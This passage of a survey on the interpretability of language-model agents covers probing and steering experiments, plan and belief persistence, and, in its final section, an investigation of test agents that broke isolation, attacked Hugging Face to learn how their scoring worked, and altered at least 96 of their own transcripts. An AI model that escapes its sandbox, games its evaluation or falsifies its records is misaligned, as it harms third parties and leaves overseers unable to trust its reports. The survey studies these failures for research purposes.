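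Something at the end of the prompt should predict the error, since the model's answer depends only on the prompt and on any random choice of words. The probe's success shows that a simple weighted sum of activations is enough to predict it, but not what that sum represents. It could be a decision to use a search box, or some property of the page that makes mistakes more likely, such as a very long list of actions.

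### Steering the agent back to the list

As in the Sokoban experiments, the researchers added the probe's direction to the activations to find out whether it affects behaviour:

v = −(w/σ) / ‖w/σ‖

h′ = h + αv

Here w is the probe's list of weights, σ is how much each activation varies in the training data, h is the list of activations and α is the strength of the push. The minus sign makes the push go towards valid actions. They tried this at several points in the text, and also tried strengthening and weakening parts of the network. The best results were:

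| Intervention | Invented actions fixed | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at the end of the prompt | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Steering where the model starts to specify the page element | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Steering just before the element's identifier | 46.3% | 10.1% |
| Changing the strength of selected components | 8.9% | 2.4% |

Valid actions are about twice as common as invented ones, so breaking 1% of the valid actions affects about twice as many actions as fixing 1% of the invented ones. In 1,000 actions with the original error rate, the best steering would reduce invented actions from 326 to about 95. The best change to components would reduce them only to about 313.

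The 0.80 is for the probe's early prediction at the end of the prompt, where steering fixed less than half of the errors. The 85% comes from steering later, after the model has written its thought and begun its action. The percentages are consistent with a test on only 41 invented actions, so they are fairly rough.

"Fixed" means only that the new action was on the list, so the steered agent could have clicked a link to CarMax's privacy policy and still counted as a success. Aghzal and colleagues changed single steps and did not measure whether steering helped the agent complete its tasks.

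The researchers then changed how the prompt presented the actions, from JSON, a data format, to a numbered list, and kept the tasks and element identifiers the same. The same steering direction now fixed 58.1% of errors and still broke 7.0% of valid actions. The probes also got worse. They conclude that the direction is tied to the format and doesn't represent the error alone.

That is probably right, but the comparison changed the order of the model's output as well as the format. The model originally specified the page element before writing the element's visible text, but in the new version it had to write the text first. By the time steering took effect, the agent had already named the button, which may have made the choice harder to change. Testing a numbered list that kept the original order would separate the two explanations.

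### Looking for the parts responsible

Aghzal and colleagues argue that the usual methods for explaining networks rely on assumptions that fail for agents. One is localizability, the assumption that a few components and a few input positions account for a behaviour.

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Earlier research on a different kind of invented answer found that feed-forward networks can drown out what the attention heads copied from a source document. The web agent might fail in the same way, by losing what it copied from the action list.

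To test single components, the researchers took steps where the agent had acted correctly, and either made one feed-forward network ten times stronger or added noise to one attention head. Some of these changes produced invalid actions, but they were often gibberish, such as "VA R-1000000000". The agent's natural errors look more like "Search make, model, or keyword", which makes sense but isn't on the page. Producing gibberish by damaging a component therefore does little to explain the natural errors.

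They also tried more than 40 combinations of changes. The best one tripled the strength of every attention head in layer 22 and halved that of three feed-forward networks, which fixed the 8.9% shown in the table. Changing the ten attention heads with the largest individual effects fixed only about 4.5%.

These results are evidence against the idea that a small set of faulty components causes the errors, but multiplying a component's whole output by a fixed number is a crude change. Steering fixed most errors by adding a single direction in one layer, so the information that matters may pass through one place even if many components help to produce it.

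### Inputs that back each other up

The researchers also looked for the part of the prompt that led the model to write "Search". They added noise to one part at a time and measured the probability of that word. Noise in the action list lowered the probability to 0.33, while noise in the task description left it at 0.67. The list clearly matters, but the test doesn't show which property of the list leads to the error.

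They then restored the original activations at different layers to see where the probability recovered. Restoring the last layer produced by far the largest recovery, 0.36. This is weak evidence of where the model makes the choice, because restoring the last layer at the position where the word appears brings back the original output almost by definition. The replayed activations in the robot-arm experiments had much the same weakness.

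Valid actions provide the clearest evidence that agents are different. In about half of them, the agent had already used the same page element. When the researchers corrupted the action list in these cases, the agent still chose the right element because it could copy the element from the record of its own actions, but corrupting the list did change the choice when the list was the only source. The input the agent relies on therefore varies from step to step, and the agent creates some of the backup copies itself by acting.

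Removing one input at a time underestimates the importance of any input that is repeated elsewhere, as with the customer's message in the refund case. This may explain why corrupting the task description hardly mattered here. The agent writes a one-sentence thought before each action, and if that sentence mentions searching, the model can produce the word "Search" without the task description. The researchers did not corrupt the thought in this experiment, so it would be a good input to try next.

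### Two runs that quickly stop being comparable

Another assumption is stationarity, meaning that different steps share the fixed baseline that activation patching needs. In a question about the Eiffel Tower, one can replace the name with "Colosseum" and change nothing else. But an agent's valid and invented actions usually come from different websites, tasks and histories, so they don't share such a baseline.

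Aghzal and colleagues tried to make matched pairs by starting from a step with a valid action, deleting that action from the list and running the agent again. The agent invented an element in only 38% of cases. In the others it presumably picked something else from the list, as it should.

They then let both versions continue. At the next step, the two runs chose the same action only 28% of the time. The similarity between their pages, measured as the number of words on both pages divided by the number on either, fell from 1 to 0.52 after one step. Swapping activations between the two runs at later steps would therefore mix up many differences at once.

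This is strong evidence against patching between the later steps of such runs, but weaker evidence against patching altogether. At the step where the action is deleted, both versions still have the same page, task and history. The 38% of pairs that produce an error could therefore be useful for studying that step, especially if the researchers replaced the deleted action with one of the same length. However, these errors might differ from natural ones, where the agent ignores a good action that is still on the list.

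Patching is easier when the context stays fixed. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) mostly studied single requests in which a model chooses from a fixed list of tools, such as a weather service or a calendar. They swapped the outputs of individual components between requests and found two attention heads in a small Gemma model that had particularly large effects on the choice. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering switched the call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of tool pairs. They say the components carry part of the preference for a tool but are not a complete mechanism. Still, the contrast suggests that the changing context causes much of the difficulty with the web agent.

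### When the decision forms

Temporal locality is the assumption that a decision forms at a single, identifiable moment. Aghzal and colleagues argue that the early probe contradicts this, because a signal of the error exists before the model starts writing and grows stronger as it writes. The steering results partly support them. Steering at the end of the prompt prevented some errors, but steering later prevented many more, so the choice was apparently still open when the model began its answer.

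Their suspicion that a commitment builds up over several steps is plausible, but all their probes read positions within a single step. A probe could score 0.80 at the end of the prompt even if the model worked everything out afresh from the current page. To test the idea, one could keep the page and task the same, replace the agent's earlier steps with different ones, and see whether the probe's score and the error rate change.

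This also affects how to classify the invented button. In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues distinguish surface-level failures, which come from a local mistake in the output, from trajectory-level failures, which develop over a run. The web study shows that the agent's history can help it choose correctly, but not that a history of many steps causes the error. Plans can also fade as the context grows, so an early commitment doesn't necessarily cause a later mistake.

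### Features that don't name the error

The researchers also tried a published SAE trained on ordinary text, with 131,072 features. They ranked the features by how differently each responded to invented and valid actions. The top ten mostly promoted words with no evident connection to the error.

Aghzal and colleagues suggest that an SAE trained only on text may not learn concepts such as keeping track of a goal, and that SAEs trained on agent runs might do better. But they looked only at the last layer, where much of the activity concerns the next word, although steering had worked best ten layers earlier. Repeating the search at that earlier layer would be an easy next step.

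Tatsat and Shater (2026) had a similar problem with larger models. In *Beyond the Black Box*, they used published SAEs for GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B to predict whether an agent's next step needed a tool. Their predictors, trained on recorded agent runs, were right 75.3% and 71.4% of the time, respectively. But the most useful features stood for things like numbers, punctuation and legal language, which may well go along with requests that need a tool but don't explain why the agent calls one. Probes on the ordinary activations also predicted better than the SAE features.

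Tatsat and Shater switched off the top ten features for GPT-OSS and found that 4 of 10 predictions changed. This shows which features the monitor uses, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show which ones the agent uses, since they never changed the activations while the agent was choosing an action.

### Why a good predictor may explain little

A predictor can score well by recognising difficult situations. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example with two programming tasks that an agent attempts ten times each. It fails once on the easier task and nine times on the harder one. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. The AUC then works out as follows:

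1. There are 10 failures and 10 successes, which make 100 pairs.
2. In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the harder task and the success from the easier one, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
3. In 18 pairs, both attempts are at the same task, so the scores tie. Each tie counts as half.
4. In the last pair, the predictor gets the order wrong.
5. The AUC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90.

This looks excellent, but the predictor can't tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

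Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then tested linear probes on two larger coding agents, which run on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2. They used recordings from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026), which included ten attempts at each of 500 tasks. When they compared only attempts at the same task, the probes predicted failure during the first ten turns with an average AUC of 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna. For Laguna, the test made a true AUC of 0.554 or more unlikely, though a weaker signal could still exist.

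By contrast, *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 after one round for an agent built on Qwen-2.5-7B in a crafting game. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest that such early success may come from recognising hard tasks. Because the games and models differ, only the same comparison within tasks would show whether that explains the result.

Silva and colleagues had used the recordings for a different question. Their probes detected whether the code currently passed its tests, with an AUC of up to 0.83, and predicted the results of future edits better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead. But every run starts with failing tests, so part of the first result could come from detecting how far the run has got. For Laguna, prediction stayed slightly better than chance 50 steps ahead, as one would expect if the probe were partly detecting the difficulty of the task. Silva and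 colleagues state that "decodability is not causality", and they did not try steering.

These points don't refute the web study. Predicting one invalid action is easier than predicting the result of a long run, and steering showed that the web probe's direction affects behaviour. But almost every pair behind the probe's AUC of 0.80 compares actions on different pages. A predictor that uses only simple facts about each page, such as how many actions it offers and whether it has a search box, would be a useful baseline. Wu and colleagues ran a similar check on their predictor of wrong tool calls, which had scored 0.74 to 0.79. A property of the tool lists that requires no model scored 0.72 to 0.75. Among lists with that property, their predictor scored only 0.51 to 0.63.

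The results may also change with stronger agents. Across 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that failures tended to be harder to predict from the record of a run as the models improved. The AUC within tasks was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The web study covers one small model and one kind of error. Aghzal and colleagues cite their earlier study, *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026), as evidence that stronger models also invent page elements, but that doesn't show that the same direction or components are involved. They also argue that the three assumptions fail for robots, coding agents and agents that call tools, but they base this on other people's descriptions of failures rather than similar experiments.

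An explanation of the CarMax error should let us predict whether the agent would still invent a search box if the task said "browse" instead of "find", or if the list had ten actions instead of a hundred. Researchers at Anthropic tested whether tools that read a model's activations help with predictions like these. They gave the tools to AI agents and asked them to predict how the model's behaviour would change in experiments such as edits to its prompt. These agents did no better than agents that had only the transcript.

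## Language agents in household tasks and repeated games: whether plans and beliefs persist

The study of the web agent did not establish whether a commitment builds up over several steps. This is easier to study when an agent writes a plan, because researchers know what the commitment is and when the agent made it. But a written plan may stop influencing the agent's actions while it is still in the history, and an agent can behave consistently without having stored a plan.

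### Replaying a run without its plan

In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta studied agents in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as heating food and putting it on a table. Just before the agent's second action, they asked it to list the actions it would take. The request and the answer, which they call the plan exchange, then stayed in its history. They measured the effect of this exchange with a method called replay pairing:

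1. They let the agent play with the plan exchange in its history, and saved the model's activations just before each action.
2. They gave the model the same observations, thoughts and actions again, but left out the plan exchange.
3. They saved the activations at the same points and discarded the model's new answers, so the second run could not take a different course.

If h_A is the list of activations with the plan exchange and h_B the list without it, then

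contrast = 1 − cos(h_A, h_B)

Here cos is the cosine similarity used in the robot-arm experiments, so a larger contrast means a bigger difference. Before the plan exchange, the two histories were identical and the contrast was practically zero.

On Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, the contrast averaged 0.453 (an angle of about 57 degrees) at the first action after the plan and 0.110 (about 27 degrees) at the second. A smaller Llama model showed a similar drop, from 0.382 to 0.068. On Qwen3 32B, which reasons at length before acting, the contrast grew during the run, to about 0.13. That test covered only 15 tasks with longer runs, and its final value is close to the 70B model's value at the second action, so it mainly shows that the quick drop isn't universal.

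### Why a fading contrast does not show a forgotten plan

At the first action, the model has just read a plan in one version and not in the other. Any long message might produce a large contrast there, even if it had nothing to do with the plan. By the second action, both versions end with the same thought, action and observation, which makes them more alike. Mehta and Datta list the differences in length, word position and structure as confounds, and say that filler text of the same length or a shuffled plan would help to separate their effects from the effect of the plan's content.

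The agent may also copy the plan into its later thoughts. For example, if the plan is to heat a tomato, the agent's next thought might be that it has the tomato and needs the microwave. The replay includes this thought, so the version without the plan still contains part of it. The contrast could then fall even though the agent was following its plan. In the refund case, the agent's written decision similarly made the customer's message look unimportant. Removing the model's reasoning from only one version doesn't solve this, because in one test the removal made the two versions differ even before the plan.

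The model in the second version was never given the plan, so it had no plan to lose. In the first version, the plan stays in the context window, where the model can use it again whenever it becomes relevant. A small difference in activations might also change an action. Comparing the discarded answers with the original actions would have tested this directly.

Mehta and Datta also looked at 31 runs in which another language model judged that the agent had strayed from its plan. The contrast fell below 0.05 an average of 4.45 steps before the first judged departure. This drop may not be a warning sign, because the contrast falls quickly in most runs and so would often fall before anything that happens late. The same measurement on runs in which the agent kept to its plan would show whether the drop helps predict departures.

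### Keeping the plan but losing the history

Long runs can exceed the context window, so developers often shorten or delete old messages. Mehta and Datta tested four ways of doing this, with 150 runs of Llama 3.1 70B for each:

| What the agent could still read | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Everything | 56.7% |
| Its instructions and the last four messages | 22.0% |
| The same, plus the plan | 20.7% |
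| The same, plus occasional reminders of the plan | 24.7% |

Keeping the plan made no useful difference, since 20.7% and 22.0% are only two runs apart. The agent had probably lost other information it needed, such as which cupboards it had already searched. A plan may help only an agent that also knows how far it has got, so this test doesn't show that the plan was useless. The surviving records lack results for individual tasks, so nobody can work out how precise the percentages are.

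Reminders did help coding agents in *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 21,120 runs of agents fixing bugs. The standard plan, written by people, was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code and check the change. Reminding agents of the plan every five steps made them depart from it less and raised their success rate. These agents still had their history, which may explain why reminders helped them more.

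Liu and colleagues score how well an agent follows a plan by multiplying three fractions and taking the cube root. The fractions measure how many planned phases appear, how many appear in the right order, and how well the agent avoids kinds of work not in the plan. An agent that writes its test before reading the code, but otherwise follows the plan, scores (1 × ¾ × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91.

A high score doesn't show that an agent is using its plan, because agents given no plan fell back on workflows learned in training, which overlapped with the standard one. The plan's influence is visible only when someone changes the plan. Removing a phase harmed performance even for agents that usually skipped that phase, so a line of a plan can affect a run even if the agent never carries it out. Agents also performed worse with a bad plan than with no plan.

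An agent may follow its plan and still misread the situation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, used one model to set subgoals and another to choose actions. They asked both to describe the same observation and found at least one contradiction in 85% of failed runs. In a Sokoban puzzle, for example, the acting model described a box as one column farther right than it was, then pushed it into a position where it got stuck. Giving a pair of GPT-5.6 models correct descriptions reduced disagreements from 61.9% to 7.3% of the handovers checked and raised success from 47.2% to 84.1%. The correct descriptions also fixed errors the two models shared, so the improvement can't be attributed to reduced disagreement alone. The result does suggest that an explanation should include the agent's interpretation of the situation as well as its plan.

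### Tracking a belief through a repeated game

An agent's view of another player is harder to check against a fixed answer, because the other player may respond to what the agent does. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, studied this in the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The model's points are:

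| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Model defects | 5 | 1 |

A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 played 30 rounds against one of five fixed opponents, without knowing which. In each round, it saw the moves from the last ten rounds and a statement that the game had a 70% chance of continuing after each round. It reasoned in writing before choosing its move.

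"Belief" here means the model's answer to a question about its opponent. The researchers tracked it in three stages:

1. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, asked the model what kind of opponent it faced and what it would do, and read the probability of each answer.
2. They deleted one sentence at a time and measured how much the model's predictions for later sentences changed.
3. They translated activations from different layers into the words they made the model more likely to write, to look for ideas that the reasoning didn't mention.

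In one game against an opponent that always cooperates, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. The lasting defection was the best response to an accurate belief about the opponent, although it looks like a breakdown of trust. The switch earned the model 7 × 3 + 23 × 5 = 136 points, compared with 90 for cooperating throughout. In round 14 of a game against the same kind of opponent, the model's belief settled after about 34 sentences of reasoning, and the probability of defecting jumped within about five more.

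### How a wrong belief confirms itself

The harmful case is tit-for-tat, an opponent that cooperates first and then copies the model's previous move. Here a mistaken belief can produce its own evidence:

1. **Belief:** the model suspects that the opponent will defect or try to exploit it.
2. **Action:** the model defects to protect itself.
3. **Opponent's response:** tit-for-tat copies this and defects in the next round.
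4. **Apparent confirmation:** the record now shows a defecting opponent, and the model reasons from that record in the next round.

Tit-for-tat never defects first, so every defection the model saw copied one of its own. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the visible record is the same as for an opponent that always defects. Even a perfect reasoner could not tell the two opponents apart without trying cooperation.

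One cooperative move would test the belief. Against tit-for-tat, it earns nothing in that round but restores cooperation from the next, which earns 0.7 × 3/(1 − 0.7) = 7 points on average. Defecting for the rest of the game would earn 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3. Against an opponent that always defects, the test loses one point. The test therefore raises the expected score if the probability of tit-for-tat is above about 21%. A model that is almost certain, wrongly, that its opponent always defects would expect the test to lower its score, so it has no reason to run it and correct the belief.

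The average probability the model gave to tit-for-tat fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, while the probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. The model expressed confusion less often as the games went on, whether or not its belief was right. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with the wrong answer about tit-for-tat, the model had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and abandoned it. Reasoning raised the probability of the best move against the other four opponents but lowered it from 0.71 to 0.35 against tit-for-tat.

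Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe early commitment to a hypothesis as self-reinforcing. The game results support this, but a false belief may not be the only cause of the model's defections. Against an opponent that played at random, the model identified the opponent only 26% of the time yet chose defection, the best move, with an average probability of 0.87. It seems to defect when it is unsure, and some of its defections against tit-for-tat may come from the same habit. The researchers did not test the effect of changing the model's beliefs. One could insert a cooperative exchange into the record and check whether both belief and action recover. The study also covers only one fairly small model and opponents that never learn.

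The activations sometimes contained ideas that were missing from the text. In one round against tit-for-tat, words such as "exploit" appeared in the decoded activations 605 tokens before the model wrote them. But the researchers collected the top 20 words at every position, which gives any theme many chances to appear. They also didn't test whether removing these ideas would change the decision.

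Beliefs can also persist when nobody is responding to the agent. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) examined agents that write down their current belief at each step. When a belief was wrong, the next one named the same wrong answer in 66% of cases. The untrained agents also often answered while their written belief still listed several possibilities. Training made agents act on their written beliefs, so the text explains their answers better, but errors in those beliefs lead to wrong answers. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) treats a settled internal state as evidence of commitment, not of failure or success, since consistent behaviour can still be wrong.

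### Plans that the text does not mention

A model could also have a plan that it never writes down, and someone overseeing it by reading its text could miss that plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts something as a latent plan only if part of the model's activations represents a later word and causes the model to write it, and the same part also causes the model to choose earlier words that fit. A probe that predicts the later word is not enough to show a plan, because it doesn't test these causal effects.

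In their simplest example, the model has to name the job of someone who handles financial records. The answer is "accountant", so the model has to write "an" before it. In Qwen3 14B, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely, so the model was planning, but only one word ahead. The two smallest Qwen3 models always wrote "a".

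Rhyming requires planning further ahead. Earlier work at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a first line ending in "grab it", selected "rabbit" in advance and wrote the second line to lead to it. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 models often identified a rhyme early but seldom wrote the rest of the line to lead to it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for where language models hold a planned rhyme. They gave 14 open models the first line of a couplet and trained probes on the activations at the line break. In the largest models of all three families they tested, the probes predicted the coming rhyme well. They then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. Patching one layer at the line break shifted the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma 3 27B, but hardly ever in the other 13 models. In most of those, the rhyme changed only when they patched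 the activations at the last word of the first line.

Gemma appears to carry the rhyme forward to the line break, where it is available for later words. Most of the other models seem to go back to the original word instead, although the rhyme is readable at the line break in them too. Ma and Rui traced most of Gemma's effect to five attention heads. The patching tests used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between Gemma and the rest is large.

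Plans for actions are harder to read. Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder to predict several of GPT-OSS-20B's next moves in a grid at once from its activations. The decoder got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterwards. Its best result for getting all of the next five moves right was 7.3%, using activations recorded before the reasoning. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, but moves in a grid often repeat, so a fairer comparison would be guessing that the model keeps moving in the same direction. The model's activations seem to hold far less of a route than those of the Sokoban agent, whose memory contained a plan for the whole puzzle.

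How a model computes its answers may also change during a run. Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, skipped one layer at a time and measured the effect on later layers. In the first turn of a coding task, the effects were mostly small and local. By the fourth, they were larger and reached much deeper into the network. Later turns also contained more layer updates that opposed the existing activations, which Cui and Luo interpret as the model correcting its earlier state.

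If this is right, a probe or steering direction from the first turn may not work in the fifth. But some of the apparent deepening could be due to length alone. The text gets longer with every turn, and their measure takes the largest effect at any position, so a longer text is more likely to contain a large one. They repeated the test on other tasks and another model, but not with first turns padded to the length of later ones.

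### Text, activations or a fresh start

A language model normally computes its activations from the text in its context. Once the text is gone, the activations that depended on it are gone too, unlike the Sokoban agent's memory. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested this with a hidden choice. They asked models to think of a secret word and answer guesses about its letters. After four turns, they copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked for the word. In each of the others, they asked whether it was a particular word, either the revealed word or another that fitted the earlier answers. A consistent player should confirm the word it reveals and reject the rest.

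| Model | Consistent games, earlier reasoning deleted | Consistent games, earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% |

They also offer a proof that an agent which sees only the public conversation can't keep a secret of this kind. If two words fit the conversation so far, the agent's next answer has the same probabilities whichever one it chose earlier. The proof has a gap, since an agent that always worked out the same word from the same conversation would be consistent without storing anything. The low scores show that these models rarely managed this. Short private notes worked about as well as keeping all the reasoning in most of the Hangman tests. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) points out that an assistant makes a false statement about its own state if it says it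 has picked a number when none exists anywhere in the system. An agent's statement that it has a plan likewise needs to be checked against whether the plan exists anywhere in the system.

When the strategy is in the text, an explanation of one step should trace the action to the sentences that produced it, including any later copies of them. Editing those sentences should then change the action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test within single steps in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. GPT-OSS-20B's preferred move in a grid usually settled about halfway through its reasoning. When they transplanted part of the reasoning from another decision, the model's choice followed the transplanted text. Their edits to activations during reasoning had much less effect.

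When an agent's strategy is in its activations, reading them at a single step can reveal more than the text does. For example, probes can read a planned rhyme from Gemma's activations. But the same probes also worked in models that didn't use the information at that point, so an explanation needs a causal test at the place where the probe reads the plan. Even if the rhyme passes that test, a plan for the next line of a poem isn't evidence that an agent keeps a plan from one action to the next.

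The agent may also work out its strategy again at each step. Okcu and colleagues gave their model the current grid at every move but none of its earlier moves or reasoning, so any consistent route had to come from solving the same problem again. An explanation of one step can then be complete for that step, but it can't include a stored commitment because there isn't one. Predicting the next steps requires knowing how the situation will change and how the model will respond.

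The game against tit-for-tat belongs mostly to this last kind. The prompt contained the recent moves but not the model's earlier reasoning, so the model had to form its belief again in every round. The belief lasted because the model's own defections had filled the record with evidence for it. Someone explaining a single round could correctly say that the model defected because its opponent had defected ten times in a row, but would leave out that the model had caused all ten of those defections.

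## OpenAI's agents in July 2026: inferring intentions from long records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Explaining why they did it involves the same problem as in the repeated games, but on a much larger scale. Hundreds of agents took part, each agent's messages became inputs for the others, and the runs were far too long for anyone to read in full.

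The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each one had to attack a given program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

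The agents may have been looking for solutions to their tasks, or for information about the scoring that would help them cheat. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that they broke in to steal solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. This matters to developers because keeping the solutions secret would not stop agents that want to tamper with the scoring.

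### What the investigators could read

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts containing each agent's actions and unedited written reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the attacking agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Nearly all the others ran on a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release.

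OpenAI picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, and these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. After OpenAI provided a broader set, the investigators took 100 messages at random and checked whether they had the senders' transcripts. They traced 93 to the exact action that sent them and believed they had found the sender of six more. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the message board.

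Some of the record was false because agents had altered what at least 96 transcripts showed about their actions. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of such alterations, but a careful forgery would have been harder to find. OpenAI also set the period under review, which ended on 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own report covers the following days as well.

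### From written reasons to a motive

A single step is usually consistent with several motives. For example, one passage by an agent that led part of the attack supports three explanations. The agent wrote that other agents' logs might cover its exact task, that even failed attempts might contain new ideas, and that it "can help broader ecosystem".

The investigators therefore looked at the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. GPT-5.6 Sol tagged every reason it found in each agent's transcript:

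| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

It is unclear which of the top two motives was more common. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose learning about the scoring for about 60 and finding solutions or other attempts for about 30. But records of other attempts might also reveal how the scoring worked. The investigators say that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and they had no time to check the tags in detail.

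The history of the message board is better evidence. Agents set it up on 8 July and within hours had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They held back from simply submitting it because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring would also check whether they had used the specified weakness. Many had decided that using that weakness was impossible for their task. They may well have been right, since ExploitGym's creators estimate that it is impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs. METR believes that from the evening of 9 July until the attack, most activity on the board was aimed at making a flag obtained in another way look legitimate.

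A search for information about the scoring fits this history well, and better than a search for solutions does, at least for agents that thought no solution existed. METR's conclusion about the group therefore looks sound, but the split between 60 and 30 individual agents is much less certain. METR writes only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scoring, and calls its answers preliminary.

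The agents were wrong about the scoring. OpenAI was not checking how they obtained the flag, so they could have submitted it and passed. The attack would seem pointless to someone who knew the true rules but not what the agents believed.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records adds some doubt. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its description of a plainly deceptive act didn't make the deception clear. A second GPT-5.6 Sol agent, asked to review the case, replied that the first might have overstated the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol might also mistake an agent's excuse for its motive. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis, because OpenAI let METR publish only thirty excerpts of the original reasoning.

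The agents' written reasoning may also have been incomplete. METR searched for agents planning to disguise their reasoning to fool the scoring and found none, although many planned to disguise their actions. This makes the reasoning more credible, but an agent could still leave out a reason without planning to.

### A definition of intention that can be tested

A definition based on behaviour would depend less on what an agent writes. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) propose roughly that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a more precise definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, under which an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had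 that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Suppose the money is worth 100 to him and the garage is worth 40. The fire leaves him 60 better off, and doing nothing leaves him at 0. We can now assure each outcome in turn:

1. If Bob gets the money anyway, doing nothing is worth 100, which is better than 60. He therefore intended to get the money.
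2. If Alice's car is destroyed anyway, doing nothing is still worth 0, and he still prefers the fire. He therefore did not intend to destroy the car.

In symbols, the main condition is

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with the outcome fixed as it would be under π]

Here U is what the agent values, π is the policy it followed, π′ is an alternative policy, and E is the average. Agents often have several reasons, so Ward and colleagues look for a smallest set of outcomes that satisfies the condition and count every outcome in it as intended.

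The definition also covers means to an end. If the agent in the key-and-door example goes straight to the door when it starts with the key in its hand, then it intends to get the key when it starts without it. The agent does not need to store a plan like those found in the Sokoban agent. The definition applies to a whole policy rather than to single actions, which makes it better suited to long runs.

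Ward and colleagues criticise Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's full definition of intending to bring about an outcome. Suppose a video app earns a reward when its user watches, and a larger one when the user falls asleep with the app running. The app can't make the user fall asleep. Under the older definition, it still intends the user to fall asleep, because that is the best possible outcome, and doesn't intend the viewing, which the app does cause.

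We usually don't know what a real agent values, so Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural test in which they guarantee the outcome in the environment and check whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that this test matches their definition of intention if the agent always adapts optimally and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real agents don't meet these conditions, so a change in behaviour is evidence of intention but doesn't prove it.

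They apply the test to CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level during training. When other researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route.

The test can mislead if the assurance also gives the agent other information. GPT-4 translated a French text that explained how to make an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it and named the explosive. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about, or give more weight to avoiding harm.

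### Re-runs that could identify the motive

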